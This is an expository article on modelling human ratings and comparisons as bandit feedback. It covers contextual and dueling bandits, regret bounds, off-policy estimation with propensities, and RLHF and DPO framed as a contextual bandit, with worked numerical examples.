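# Human feedback as bandit feedback: what the model assumes about context, and what the evidence shows

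## What bandit feedback is, and what is meant by context

Bandit feedback is feedback on only the action a learning system took, not on the actions it could have taken instead. Much of the feedback people give computer systems has this form. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chatbot replies with four paragraphs on food safety, and the user presses the thumbs-down button. The operator's log holds the question (the prompt), the answer and the button press. The operator cannot tell from this log how the user would have reacted to a one-line answer, or to the same four paragraphs with the number of days at the top. The operator also cannot tell why this answer failed. The user may have found it too long or wrong, or may have wanted to know about the freezer.

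Researchers usually model such records as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and finds out how well only that option did. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, commissioned a machine with two arms, each of which paid out at random at a rate the player did not know. William R. Thompson had already posed the mathematical problem in 1933 for medical trials, where a doctor sees how a patient fares on one drug but not how the same patient would have fared on the other.

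### Action, reward, policy and regret

An action is what the learner does in one round, such as giving a whole answer. The reward is the number the learner tries to maximize, for example 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The context is what the learner observes before acting, here the prompt, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each context. Regret is the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. If the best policy would have received 800 thumbs-up in 1,000 rounds and the learner received 650, the learner's regret is 150. Theorists look for methods whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

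Supervised learning gives the learner much more information than bandit feedback, because the training data include the right answer. From a photograph labelled "cat", the learner can work out that the reward is 1 for replying "cat" and 0 for any other reply. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with two tables, each with a row for every context and a column for every action. Supervised learning fills in every cell, while bandit feedback fills in only one cell per row.

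In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) calls a complete row full feedback and describes a middle case, partial feedback, in which the result of one action reveals something about certain others. For example, a shop that sells a song at one price learns that the customer would also have bought it at any lower price. A thumbs-down on four paragraphs about rice, with no comment attached, doesn't reveal how the user would have rated a different answer.

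With bandit feedback, a learner sees only the reward of the action it chose, so it has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that looks worse in order to learn about it. Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 3/4. Suppose a learner tries each action once and then always chooses the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the second action gives 0 on its only trial, and the learner never chooses it again. The learner then gets 1/4 less reward per round, on average, than it would from the second action. With full feedback, the learner would correct this mistake because it would keep seeing the second action's reward even while choosing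 the first.

The need to explore adds regret. With A unrelated actions and T rounds, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows roughly as √(AT), whereas with full feedback it depends on A only through the logarithm of A. If every possible text counts as a separate action, A is enormous for a chatbot, and learning is feasible only if the learner can assume that similar answers earn similar rewards.

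Random choice also lets an analyst correct, on average, for the rewards that were not observed. Langford and Zhang use this method in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*. If a system picks among four answers with equal chances, the analyst credits the chosen answer with four times its reward and the other three with zero. Any single estimate may be far off, but over many rounds the estimates for each answer average out to its true mean reward. When the chances are unequal, the analyst divides the reward by the probability that the system would choose that answer, called its propensity. This correction cannot recover the reward of an answer that the system never gives, because its propensity is zero.

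### From the context-free bandit to reinforcement learning

The simplest model is the context-free bandit, also called the multi-armed bandit. In each round t the learner picks an action aₜ and receives a reward whose distribution depends on that action alone. Each action a therefore has one average reward, μ(a), whatever the situation, and the best policy is to repeat the best action. The regret is

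Σₜ [ maxₐ μ(a) − μ(aₜ) ].

The contextual bandit adds a step at the start of the round. The learner observes a context xₜ, picks an action aₜ, and receives a reward for that action. The average reward f(x, a) now depends on both, so the standard of comparison is a policy that picks the best action for each context:

Σₜ [ maxₐ f(xₜ, a) − f(xₜ, aₜ) ].

Observing the context before choosing an answer can matter a great deal. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are beginners, who approve of detailed answers 90% of the time and short ones 10% of the time, and the other half are experts with the opposite preferences. Across all users, both kinds of answer get 50% approval, so a context-free learner has no reason to prefer either. A contextual learner that can see which group a user belongs to can reach 90% approval.

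Real gains are smaller, but they have been large enough to make the model popular in advertising and recommendation. Langford and Zhang had in mind matching advertisements to web pages, where the page is the context, the advertisement is the action and the revenue from a click is the reward. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated news articles on Yahoo's front page as actions and a click as a reward of 1. Using a log of more than 33 million events, they estimated that their contextual method would draw 12.5% more clicks than a standard context-free one. The advantage was larger when data were scarcer.

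A learner could in principle run a separate context-free bandit for every context. With A actions, K contexts and T rounds, the regret guarantee then grows roughly as √(AKT), which is of little use when almost every prompt is new. Practical methods instead fit a model that generalises from one context to similar ones. The usual guarantees for this approach assume that the model can represent the true reward function.

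Unlike a contextual bandit, full reinforcement learning allows actions to affect later contexts. The learner observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment then moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. This repeats until the episode ends. According to Foster and Rakhlin, the difference is that the learner in reinforcement learning tries to control which situations come next.

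That makes the problem much harder. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock" with two actions at each step, one that advances the learner and one that rules out the reward, which comes only at the end. With 20 steps, random choices reach the reward about once in a million attempts. In a bandit problem, occasional random choices are merely inefficient. Foster and Rakhlin judge the theory of worst-case regret essentially complete for contextual bandits, but describe reinforcement learning over many steps as a frontier. This helps explain why researchers would rather treat human feedback as a bandit problem when they can.

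### The discount factor

Many versions of reinforcement learning weigh later rewards with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. The learner tries to maximise

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The value of an action in a given state is then its average immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. When γ = 0, only the average reward given the state and action remains. This is f(x, a) in the contextual bandit, with the state as the context. Langford and Zhang similarly call reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step "essentially the same setting" as theirs.

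The discount factor γ can change which reply is best. In an invented example, a user asks an ambiguous question. The chatbot can guess, which earns a thumbs-up six times in ten and ends the exchange, or it can ask what the user meant, which earns nothing now and a certain thumbs-up on the next turn. If a thumbs-up counts as a reward of 1, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth γ. The chatbot should therefore ask if γ is 0.9, but guess if γ is 0 or any other value below 0.6.

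Setting the discount factor γ to 0 makes the learner optimize only immediate reward, but its actions can still affect later contexts. A chatbot's answer, for example, still shapes the user's next message. Foster and Rakhlin's regret guarantees for contextual bandits hold even when later contexts depend on earlier actions, but they compare the learner only with the best actions in the contexts that actually arose. They do not account for the conversations that a better first answer would have led to.

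### Bandit feedback with and without context

The word "bandit" refers only to what the learner finds out after acting, namely the reward of the chosen action, while "contextual" refers to what it observes beforehand. A contextual bandit therefore receives bandit feedback too. The terms can be confusing because the plain multi-armed bandit has no context, so "bandit feedback" can sound like feedback without context, and a contextual bandit like a model that doesn't receive bandit feedback.

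| | Reward of the chosen action only | Rewards of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| **No context before acting** | Context-free bandit: one headline for all readers, then click or no click | Full feedback without context: pick a stock each morning, see every price at night |
| **Context before acting** | Contextual bandit: read the prompt, answer, get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Supervised classification: see the photograph, then learn the right label |

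The thumbs-down on the rice answer belongs in the lower left cell as long as the learner uses the prompt. If an analyst discards the prompts and counts only how often each style of answer got a thumbs-up, the same ratings become data for a context-free bandit.

The same model underlies much of the theory of how developers train chatbots on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a system's answers, fit a reward model to them to predict the reward of new answers, and then train the system to score well on those predictions. The judgements are often comparisons, as in a dueling bandit, where the learner shows two actions and learns only which one the person preferred.

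### Three things called context

In bandit theory, context means only what the learner observes before it acts. Slivkins's examples are the user's profile, the day of the week and the set of available actions. For a chatbot, the context would be the prompt, the earlier conversation and any stored facts about the user that the designers feed in.

In ordinary speech, "context" also covers the circumstances of the person who judges, many of which are not recorded in the data. The person asking about rice may be standing at the fridge with a hungry child. A paid annotator who rates the same answer may have been told to reward thoroughness. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the learner's data.

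If the log in the earlier example doesn't record which users are beginners and which are experts, each kind of answer earns approval half the time. The log then looks like a series of coin tosses, although the users have strong and fairly steady tastes. If the mix of users stays the same, the learner can still estimate a stable average. If the share of experts grows, the average moves and nothing in the data explains the change. The standard contextual bandit assumes this doesn't happen. In Slivkins's words, any change in rewards over time is "completely 'explained' by the observable contexts".

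People also say that a rating lacks context when they mean that it came without a reason, which is different from a circumstance. The hungry child was there before the chatbot answered, so a designer could in principle have included that fact in the observed context. The reason for the thumbs-down concerns how the answer fell short, so it could not be recorded until the user had read the answer. Two beginners in identical kitchens may both give a thumbs-down, one because the answer was long and the other because it gave the wrong number of days.

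A reason also provides information about answers the chatbot did not give. If the user complains about length, a one-line answer would probably have done better. If the user complains about the number of days, every answer with that number would have failed, however short. A stated reason can turn bandit feedback into partial feedback in Slivkins's sense, like the song sale that reveals what would have happened at lower prices. A fuller description of the user's kitchen would make the label of the row more precise, but all but one of the row's cells would still be empty.

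## Theory: the assumptions behind treating a rating as a reward

To treat a rating as a reward, researchers write the feedback in round t as

yₜ = r(xₜ, aₜ) + εₜ,

where r(x, a) is how good action a is in context x, by the standard the developer cares about, and ε is noise. If a chatbot gives the same answer to the same kind of request many times, the average rating approaches r(x, a) plus the average noise. The learner needs r(x, a) alone, or at least something that puts the actions in the same order. Whether it gets that depends on the people who rate and on how the operator collects the data.

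### What has to be true of the ratings

The noise has to average to zero for every context and action. If a user rates generously on good days and harshly on bad ones, the errors cancel over many ratings. A steady bias stays in the average however many ratings are collected. If users overrate long answers because length looks like effort, the average rating settles at r(x, a) + b(x, a), where b is the bias, and the learner picks the answer with the largest sum. A bias that is equal for all answers doesn't change their order. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, could not rule out that eBay users who rated translated product titles were partly rating the picture, the product or the purchase.

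A rating also has to mean the same thing whoever gives it. Suppose two of three users give short answers 4 stars and long answers 3, while the third gives short answers 1 star and long answers 5. Long answers have the higher average, 3.67 to 3, although two of the three users prefer short ones. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the third user cares four times as much as the others or just likes the ends of the scale.

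A rating scale that drifts over time causes similar trouble. If users become stricter during the year, and the operator tried short answers in January and long ones in December, long answers will look worse than they are. Slivkins writes that rewards in real applications stay nearly stable only for limited periods, and recommends retraining often and giving older data less weight.

The rating of an answer must not depend on what the learner did earlier, unless that history is part of the context. A user who has just read three bad answers may rate a mediocre one more highly, and then the same answer to the same prompt has no single value to estimate.

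The bandit model also assumes that an answer does not change the situations that follow. If it does, the learner undervalues answers whose benefits come later, such as a clarifying question. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, contrast the contextual bandit with medical treatment. A treatment usually has a lasting effect on the patient's condition, whereas in their bandit model each context is independent of earlier actions.

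Treating a rating as a reward assumes that whether people respond doesn't depend on their opinion. Suppose 60% of users like an answer, but only 2% of them rate it, while 10% of the other users do. Then only about 23% of the recorded ratings will be positive.

Finally, to learn from old logs, an operator needs them to include every action a new policy might choose, in every context where it might choose it. Exploration can fill gaps while the learner is still running, but not once the log is fixed.

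### What the regret guarantees promise

When ratings behave like noisy rewards, theorists can bound regret, the reward a learner loses while it learns. The simplest method tries each of A actions N times and then sticks with the one that has the best average. After N trials, an average is usually within about √(log T / N) of the truth, where T is the total number of rounds. The trials lose up to AN in reward, and a wrong choice afterwards loses roughly √(log T / N) per round. A larger N increases the first loss but reduces the second. With the best choice of N, regret grows as T^(2/3) (A log T)^(1/3).

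Methods that adjust their exploration as they go do better. UCB1, a standard algorithm, adds a bonus of √(2 log T / n) to each action's average, where n is how often it has tried that action, and picks the action with the highest total. An action can be picked because its average is high or because the learner has rarely tried it. Slivkins shows that UCB1's regret grows no faster than √(AT log T), close to the √(AT) that no method can beat in the worst case. If every other action trails the best one by a clear margin, regret grows only as log T times the sum of 1/margin over those actions.

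In a contextual bandit, running a separate learner for each of K contexts gives a rate of √(AKT). An alternative is to fix a set Π of policies in advance and measure regret only against the best of them. If contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the achievable rate is √(AT log|Π|), with no assumption about the shape of r. With a million policies, this is only about 3.7 times √(AT). The classic algorithm, Exp4, is slow because its running time per round is proportional to the number of policies, but later algorithms reach nearly the same rate by calling an ordinary classification routine.

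With two actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a √(AT) rate means a loss of about 45 approvals over 1,000 rounds and 450 over 100,000, so the loss per round falls from 0.045 to 0.0045. These guarantees apply to the feedback itself, even if it doesn't measure what the developer hoped it would. If ratings equal r + b, a learner with low regret has become good at earning r + b. The guarantees also bound the loss only relative to a benchmark, which may itself be poor.

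### A worked example: lookups and homework

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, of which 600 are quick lookups and 400 are homework questions. It can give a short answer or a long one, and users approve at these rates:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| **600 lookups** | 90% | 50% |
| **400 homework questions** | 20% | 80% |

If the chatbot always gives short answers, its average approval is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it always gives long answers, the average is also 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. A policy that gives short answers to lookups and long answers to homework questions averages 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86.

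A context-free learner has zero regret against the best single action here, as long as its choices don't depend on the type of request, because both actions are equally good on average. But it gets 240 fewer approvals per 1,000 requests than the policy that uses context.

### Learning from logs

Now suppose the operator already has a system running, and that system has a rough idea of what users want. It gave short answers to 90% of lookups and 10% of homework questions, choosing at random with those probabilities. If approvals match the average rates exactly, the log contains:

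| Request | Answer | Times given | Approvals | Propensity | Approvals ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Short | 540 | 486 | 0.9 | 540 |
| Lookup | Long | 60 | 30 | 0.1 | 300 |
| Homework | Short | 40 | 8 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Homework | Long | 360 | 288 | 0.9 | 320 |

Short answers are not better than long ones, even though users approved 494 of 580 short answers (0.85) and only 318 of 420 long ones (0.76). The rates differ this way because the old system gave most of the short answers to people with lookups, who like short answers, and most of the long ones to people with homework, whose approval rate for long answers is a little lower.

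Dividing each approval by its propensity fixes this. A short answer to a homework question had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the log, so each approval of one counts ten times. The total for short answers is 540 + 80 = 620, and for long answers 300 + 320 = 620. Over 1,000 requests, that gives 0.62 for both, which is correct. The same log can also be used to score a policy nobody has run. A policy of giving short answers to lookups and long answers to homework has a total of 540 + 320 = 860, or 0.86.

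In general, the estimate for a new policy π from n logged rounds is

V(π) = (1/n) Σₜ yₜ × π(aₜ|xₜ) / p(aₜ|xₜ),

where p(a|x) is the propensity and π(a|x) is the probability that the new policy would choose the same action. It is correct on average because the propensities cancel. In context x the old system chooses action a with probability p(a|x), and the estimator then multiplies the reward by π(a|x)/p(a|x), so the expected contribution of that action is π(a|x) r(x, a). This is exactly what the new policy would earn from it.

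The analyst needs an accurate record of how the old system made its choices, but not a model of what people like. Slivkins lists several ways operators get this record wrong. They may record the wrong probabilities. A business rule may later replace the system's choice, so that the log holds the replacement instead of the original. Or the log may point to a user profile that has changed since the system used it.

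### Why the estimate can be noisy

Small propensities make the estimate noisy. For a policy that picks one action in each context, and with correctly recorded propensities, Dudík and colleagues give the variance as

(1/n) { Var[r] + E[σ²/p] + E[r² (1 − p)/p] }.

Here r is the expected reward of the policy's action in a given context, σ² is the variance of individual ratings of that action, and p is the chance that the old system chose it. The averages run over contexts. Var[r] comes from the mix of requests and does not depend on p, but the other two terms grow as p shrinks.

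A log gives the most accurate estimates for policies that resemble the one that produced it. In the example, the typical error (one standard deviation) for "always short" is about 0.032 with 1,000 logged requests. Giving short answers to 1,000 fresh requests would reduce the error to about 0.015, so the log is as informative as a direct test on less than a quarter as many requests. The error for "always long" is about 0.055, because most requests are lookups and the old system rarely gave those a long answer. The error for the policy that uses context is 0.015, because that policy mostly agrees with the old system.

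Suppose the old system had given short answers to only 1% of homework questions. The log would contain about four such answers, and each approval would count 100 times. One approval would add 0.10 to the estimate for "always short" and two would add 0.20, when the correct contribution is 0.08. The problem grows over several turns because the analyst has to divide by the probability of the whole sequence of replies. If the old system chose each of five replies with probability 1/4, one logged conversation would count 1,024 times.

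A common remedy is to combine the weights with a reward model. The model predicts the rating of every action in every context, and the analyst uses propensity weights only to correct its errors on logged actions. Dudík and colleagues call this estimator doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the reward model or the propensities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of the two errors, so propensities off by 10% and predictions off by 0.1 give a bias of about 0.01.

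They tested the method on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems by picking a label at random and hiding whether any other label was correct. The reward model alone was badly biased. Propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust one had less variance. It also led to better policies on all nine datasets. However, the "ratings" were right-or-wrong labels, so these experiments test the correction for missing rewards, not whether people's ratings are rewards.

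### When the logging system never varies its answer

Propensity weighting fails if the old system always makes the same choice in the same context. Suppose it gave every lookup a short answer and every homework question a long one. Every propensity is then 1 or 0. The log contains 540 approvals of short answers and 320 of long ones, so the estimate for "always short" is 0.54 and the estimate for "always long" is 0.32. The true value is 0.62 for both. The estimates are too low by 0.08 and 0.30 because they omit the approvals users would have given to short homework answers and long lookup answers, which the old system never produced.

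Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that this holds generally. The estimator in effect gives a reward of zero to every action the old system never took, so its estimate is too low by exactly the expected reward of those actions. Collecting more of the same data does not correct the error.

The harm this does depends on which rating is coded as 0. Suppose the operator codes approval as 0 and disapproval as −1, while users' preferences stay the same. In the same log, the policy that uses context is now estimated at −0.14, its true score. "Always short" looks better at −0.06, but its true score is −0.38. A policy that gives long answers to lookups and short answers to homework questions never chooses the logged answer length, so its estimate is 0, the highest possible. Its true score is −0.62, the lowest of any policy.

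Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle actions that the old system never took. The operator can forbid those actions, fill in their rewards from a model, or consider only policies that rarely choose them. They found the last approach particularly effective. With all three, the operator still doesn't know how users would have rated the answers the old system never gave.

This matters in practice because companies often avoid variation on purpose. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, point out that commercial translation systems usually show only the translation with the highest model probability. In such a log, every recorded propensity is 1. If all the rewards are positive, a new system can improve its estimated score by making every logged translation more probable, including the bad ones.

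Lawrence and her co-authors prevented this by rescaling the probabilities across the log, so that raising one translation's share lowers the others', and in some versions by adding a reward model. In simulations, learning from logs without variation improved translations by up to 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. They conjecture that the variety of sentences substituted for exploration. The old system never tried two translations of one sentence, but it used similar phrases in many sentences, with varying success. Learning from these phrases in place of the missing data assumes that what works in one sentence works in another. The simulated feedback came from comparing each translation with a reference, so it had none of the biases of human raters.

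### Is the model too simple for people?

The ratings in the example so far have followed the equation, but Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that real ratings don't. The title refers to a common model of human choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). A person in this model makes more mistakes when β is smaller, but isn't biased towards any particular kind of mistake. Lindner and El-Assady call the assumption that people are unbiased and rational plainly wrong, and argue that feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic.

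They call feedback personal because personality and knowledge affect how people judge. An expert may be able to show a system nearly the best way to do a task, while a novice may only be able to say whether the result looks right. They include social and cultural norms in context. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Feedback is dynamic because people learn, get tired and lose interest during an interaction.

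A contextual bandit can account for differences between users if the system records them. If x includes whether a user is a doctor, for example, r(x, a) can differ between doctors and everyone else, but unrecorded differences remain a problem. Changes over time are harder to handle, because the same person can rate the same answer differently on Monday and Friday. The designer can add the history of the interaction to the context, but then almost no context recurs.

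Lindner and El-Assady argue for a position without reporting experiments, and much of their paper is a list of 18 open research questions. They also concede that simple models are attractive mainly because they make learning tractable. They praise B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated raters who make mistakes, skip comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw last, but note that its designers did not base these flaws on human data or on research into cognitive biases.

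One reply is that a simple model can be wrong about people and still rank actions correctly. Suppose the learner picks action â because it has the highest average rating, while a* is really best. Then r(x, â) + b(x, â) is at least r(x, a*) + b(x, a*), and rearranging gives

r(x, a*) − r(x, â) ≤ b(x, â) − b(x, a*).

The learner can't lose more than the difference in bias between the two actions. For lookups, short answers are worth 0.9 and long answers 0.5. If users overrate long answers by 0.3, they rate them 0.8, and the learner still chooses short answers. If users overrate them by 0.45, they rate them 0.95, and the learner switches to long answers and loses 0.4 on every lookup.

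This reassurance applies to direct ratings. When a system has to infer rewards from what people do, a small error in its model of them can matter much more. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an adversary can choose small biases in behaviour that make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, and regard this as the more important result.

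*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that the inferred rewards were far less accurate when the learner wrongly assumed that people follow the usual Boltzmann model than when it knew their type of irrationality. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away to notice. A learner that assumes the person can see both concludes that the nearby reward must be about as good or better. It therefore gets the ranking wrong, which the simple model was supposed to get right.

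The reply therefore works best when there are few actions and they differ greatly in quality, as with lookups and homework. A chatbot chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, many nearly equal in quality, so the text with the highest sum of reward and bias is likely to have an unusually large bias.

### Choosing when to ask

If feedback is costly and people tire of giving it, a learner might ask only when it is unsure. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, measure uncertainty by the entropy of the policy,

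H = −Σₐ π(a|x) log π(a|x),

which is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly. A policy that chooses between two answers with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69. At 95% to 5%, the entropy is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the learner would ask for help in the first situation but not in the second.

Either the expert recommends an action, which the learner always takes, or the learner chooses an action and receives a penalty if the expert would not have recommended it. Seraj and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback on three datasets where the task is to label items correctly. They used standard bandit methods and reinforcement learning algorithms with the discount factor set to 0. The learners did better than the comparison methods while querying the expert in fewer than 30% of training steps.

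More accurate experts did not always reduce regret. On the Delicious dataset, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO had an average cumulative regret of 111 when the recommending expert was right 20% of the time, 175 when it was right 60% of the time, and 137 at 80%. Seraj and colleagues suggest that a learner which always follows a good expert stops exploring, while bad advice makes it try more actions. Their theoretical bound on regret shrinks as the expert gets more accurate, so it doesn't explain this result.

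The experts were also simulated, by a program that gave the correct label with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise, so the simulation left out fatigue and consistent bias. Consistent bias is a particular problem for this method because entropy measures how uncertain the learner is, not whether it is right. If users steadily overrate long answers, the learner becomes confident that long answers are best, its entropy falls below the threshold, and it stops requesting feedback.

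## Theory: comparisons between answers, and RLHF as a contextual bandit

People who can't decide whether an answer deserves three stars or four can often say which of two answers is better. Comparisons also avoid the problem in the earlier example, where one user's extreme ratings gave long answers the higher average. If the same three users compare the answers directly, short answers win two times out of three. However, a comparison can't record whether the third user really cared more.

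### The dueling bandit

Yue and Joachims developed the dueling bandits model for search engines in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). Users tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant, so the number of clicks is a poor measure of quality. But a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results get more clicks. This shows which method did better, but not how good either one is.

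In each round of a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions, a and a′, and finds out which one won. If P(a ≻ a′) is the probability that a wins and a* is the best action, the regret is

Σₜ [ P(a* ≻ aₜ) − 1/2 + P(a* ≻ a′ₜ) − 1/2 ].

Suppose 70% of users would prefer the best ranking to the first one shown, and 60% would prefer it to the second. The regret for that round is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The learner has no regret only when it compares the best ranking with itself, which gives it no information.

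Yue and Joachims's algorithm slightly changes the current ranking method in a random direction and takes a step in that direction if the changed version wins. They prove that its regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), assuming that hidden quality varies smoothly across ranking methods and has a single peak. For a fixed list of actions, *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) gives an algorithm whose regret is optimal up to a constant factor.

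### Context, and contests without a winner

In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), the learner sees a context, such as information about the user, before it picks two actions to compare. Most earlier work had assumed that one action beats every other, and Dudík and colleagues dropped this assumption.

Suppose a third of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The population's preferences form a cycle even though each user's are consistent. If the learner could observe each user's group as context, every context would have a clear winner.

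Dudík and colleagues propose aiming for a "von Neumann winner", a policy that may choose at random and has at least an even chance against any other policy. In the example, the learner would show A, B and C a third of the time each. Such a policy always exists, because a duel between two policies is a symmetric zero-sum game and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. Unlike the winner of a Borda count, a von Neumann winner isn't affected by adding identical copies of an action.

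One of their algorithms finds this policy by running two copies of a variant of Exp4 against each other. Two faster ones rely on an ordinary classification routine.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most theory of RLHF rules out circles by assuming that every answer has a reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers a to a′ is

P(a ≻ a′ | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, a′))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)),

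where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. This is the Boltzmann model of human choice with two options and β = 1. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the better answer wins 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%.

To fit a reward model, developers minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, a₊) − r(x, a₋)),

where a₊ is the answer the annotator preferred and a₋ is the other one. If the model predicts a difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator agrees and 1.31 when the annotator disagrees. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest when the predicted difference is log(73/27), or about 1.

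The size of the difference therefore reflects how consistently annotators choose one answer, which isn't the same as how much the choice matters. If 95% prefer an answer about rice without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the difference is 2.9. If only 60% prefer an answer with a safe storage time to one with a dangerous time, because many miss the danger, the difference is 0.4.

### RLHF as a contextual bandit

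The correspondence between RLHF and the contextual dueling bandit is as follows.

| Bandit term | In RLHF |
|---|---|
| Context | The prompt, including any earlier conversation |
| Action | One whole response |
| Feedback | One bit: which of two responses the annotator preferred |
| Reward | A hidden number for each prompt and response, which the reward model estimates |
| Policy | The language model, which assigns a probability to every response |

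In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this setup and note that theorists usually assume prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Under this assumption, a response can't affect which prompt comes next.

People give bandit feedback only while the developer is collecting comparisons. Afterwards, the reward model can score any response to any prompt, so the developer can fill in the empty cells of the table from the first section. But those scores are predictions, and training the language model to maximise them favours responses that the reward model overrates.

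### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Rewards of 101 and 100 therefore predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) states the general rule, taken from earlier work: two reward functions are equivalent if

r(x, a) − r′(x, a) = f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone. No number of comparisons within prompts can distinguish between them.

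Comparing two answers removes some of the biases that affect ratings. If an annotator in a generous mood overrates both answers by the same amount, the bias cancels. An eBay user's bias from liking the product picture also cancels, provided that both translations appear beside it. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel when one answer is longer, because the difference in bias, b(x, a) − b(x, a′), remains.

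The missing constant doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt, but it matters when an operator compares prompts. Suppose an operator wants to pass a question to a human expert whenever the chatbot's best answer is poor. A reward of 1 might mean an excellent answer to one prompt and the better of two useless answers to another, so no single reward threshold will work. An operator who wants to know which topics the chatbot handles badly has the same problem.

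The constant also matters when an answer affects the next prompt. A clarifying question and a guess lead to different follow-up messages from the user. The better choice depends on which of those later situations is better, and comparing answers within each situation doesn't show this.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers usually don't maximise the estimated reward alone. They also penalise the new policy π for moving away from a reference policy π₀, which is typically the language model before this stage of training. The objective is to maximise

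E[r(x, a)] − λ E[log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x))],

where the averages are over prompts and over responses from π. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policies are the same. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If π can assign any probabilities it likes, a condition that *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes explicit, the best policy is

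π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers with rewards 1 and 0 that the reference policy gives equally often, and let λ = 0.5. The better answer gets a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and the other gets 0.5, so the better answer's probability is 3.69/4.19 = 88%.

A policy that always gives the better answer would earn more reward than the 88% policy but score lower on this objective. It would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35, for a total of 0.65. The 88% policy has a reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.72.

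The best policy also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the better answer 10% of the time, the best policy gives it only 45% of the time. The best policy never gives an answer that the reference policy never gives. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

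In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this formula is used in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, a) = λ log(π*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. In the example, the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12) = 1, which matches the original 73% preference.

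### What the regret results show

In theory, a learner that receives only comparisons can do about as well as one that receives rewards. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves this for an algorithm whose regret grows as √T in the worst case, and more slowly when the best action wins by a clear margin. The algorithm keeps every preference model that fits the data so far and requests a comparison only if those models differ on which action is best. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is correct and that preferences are never circular.

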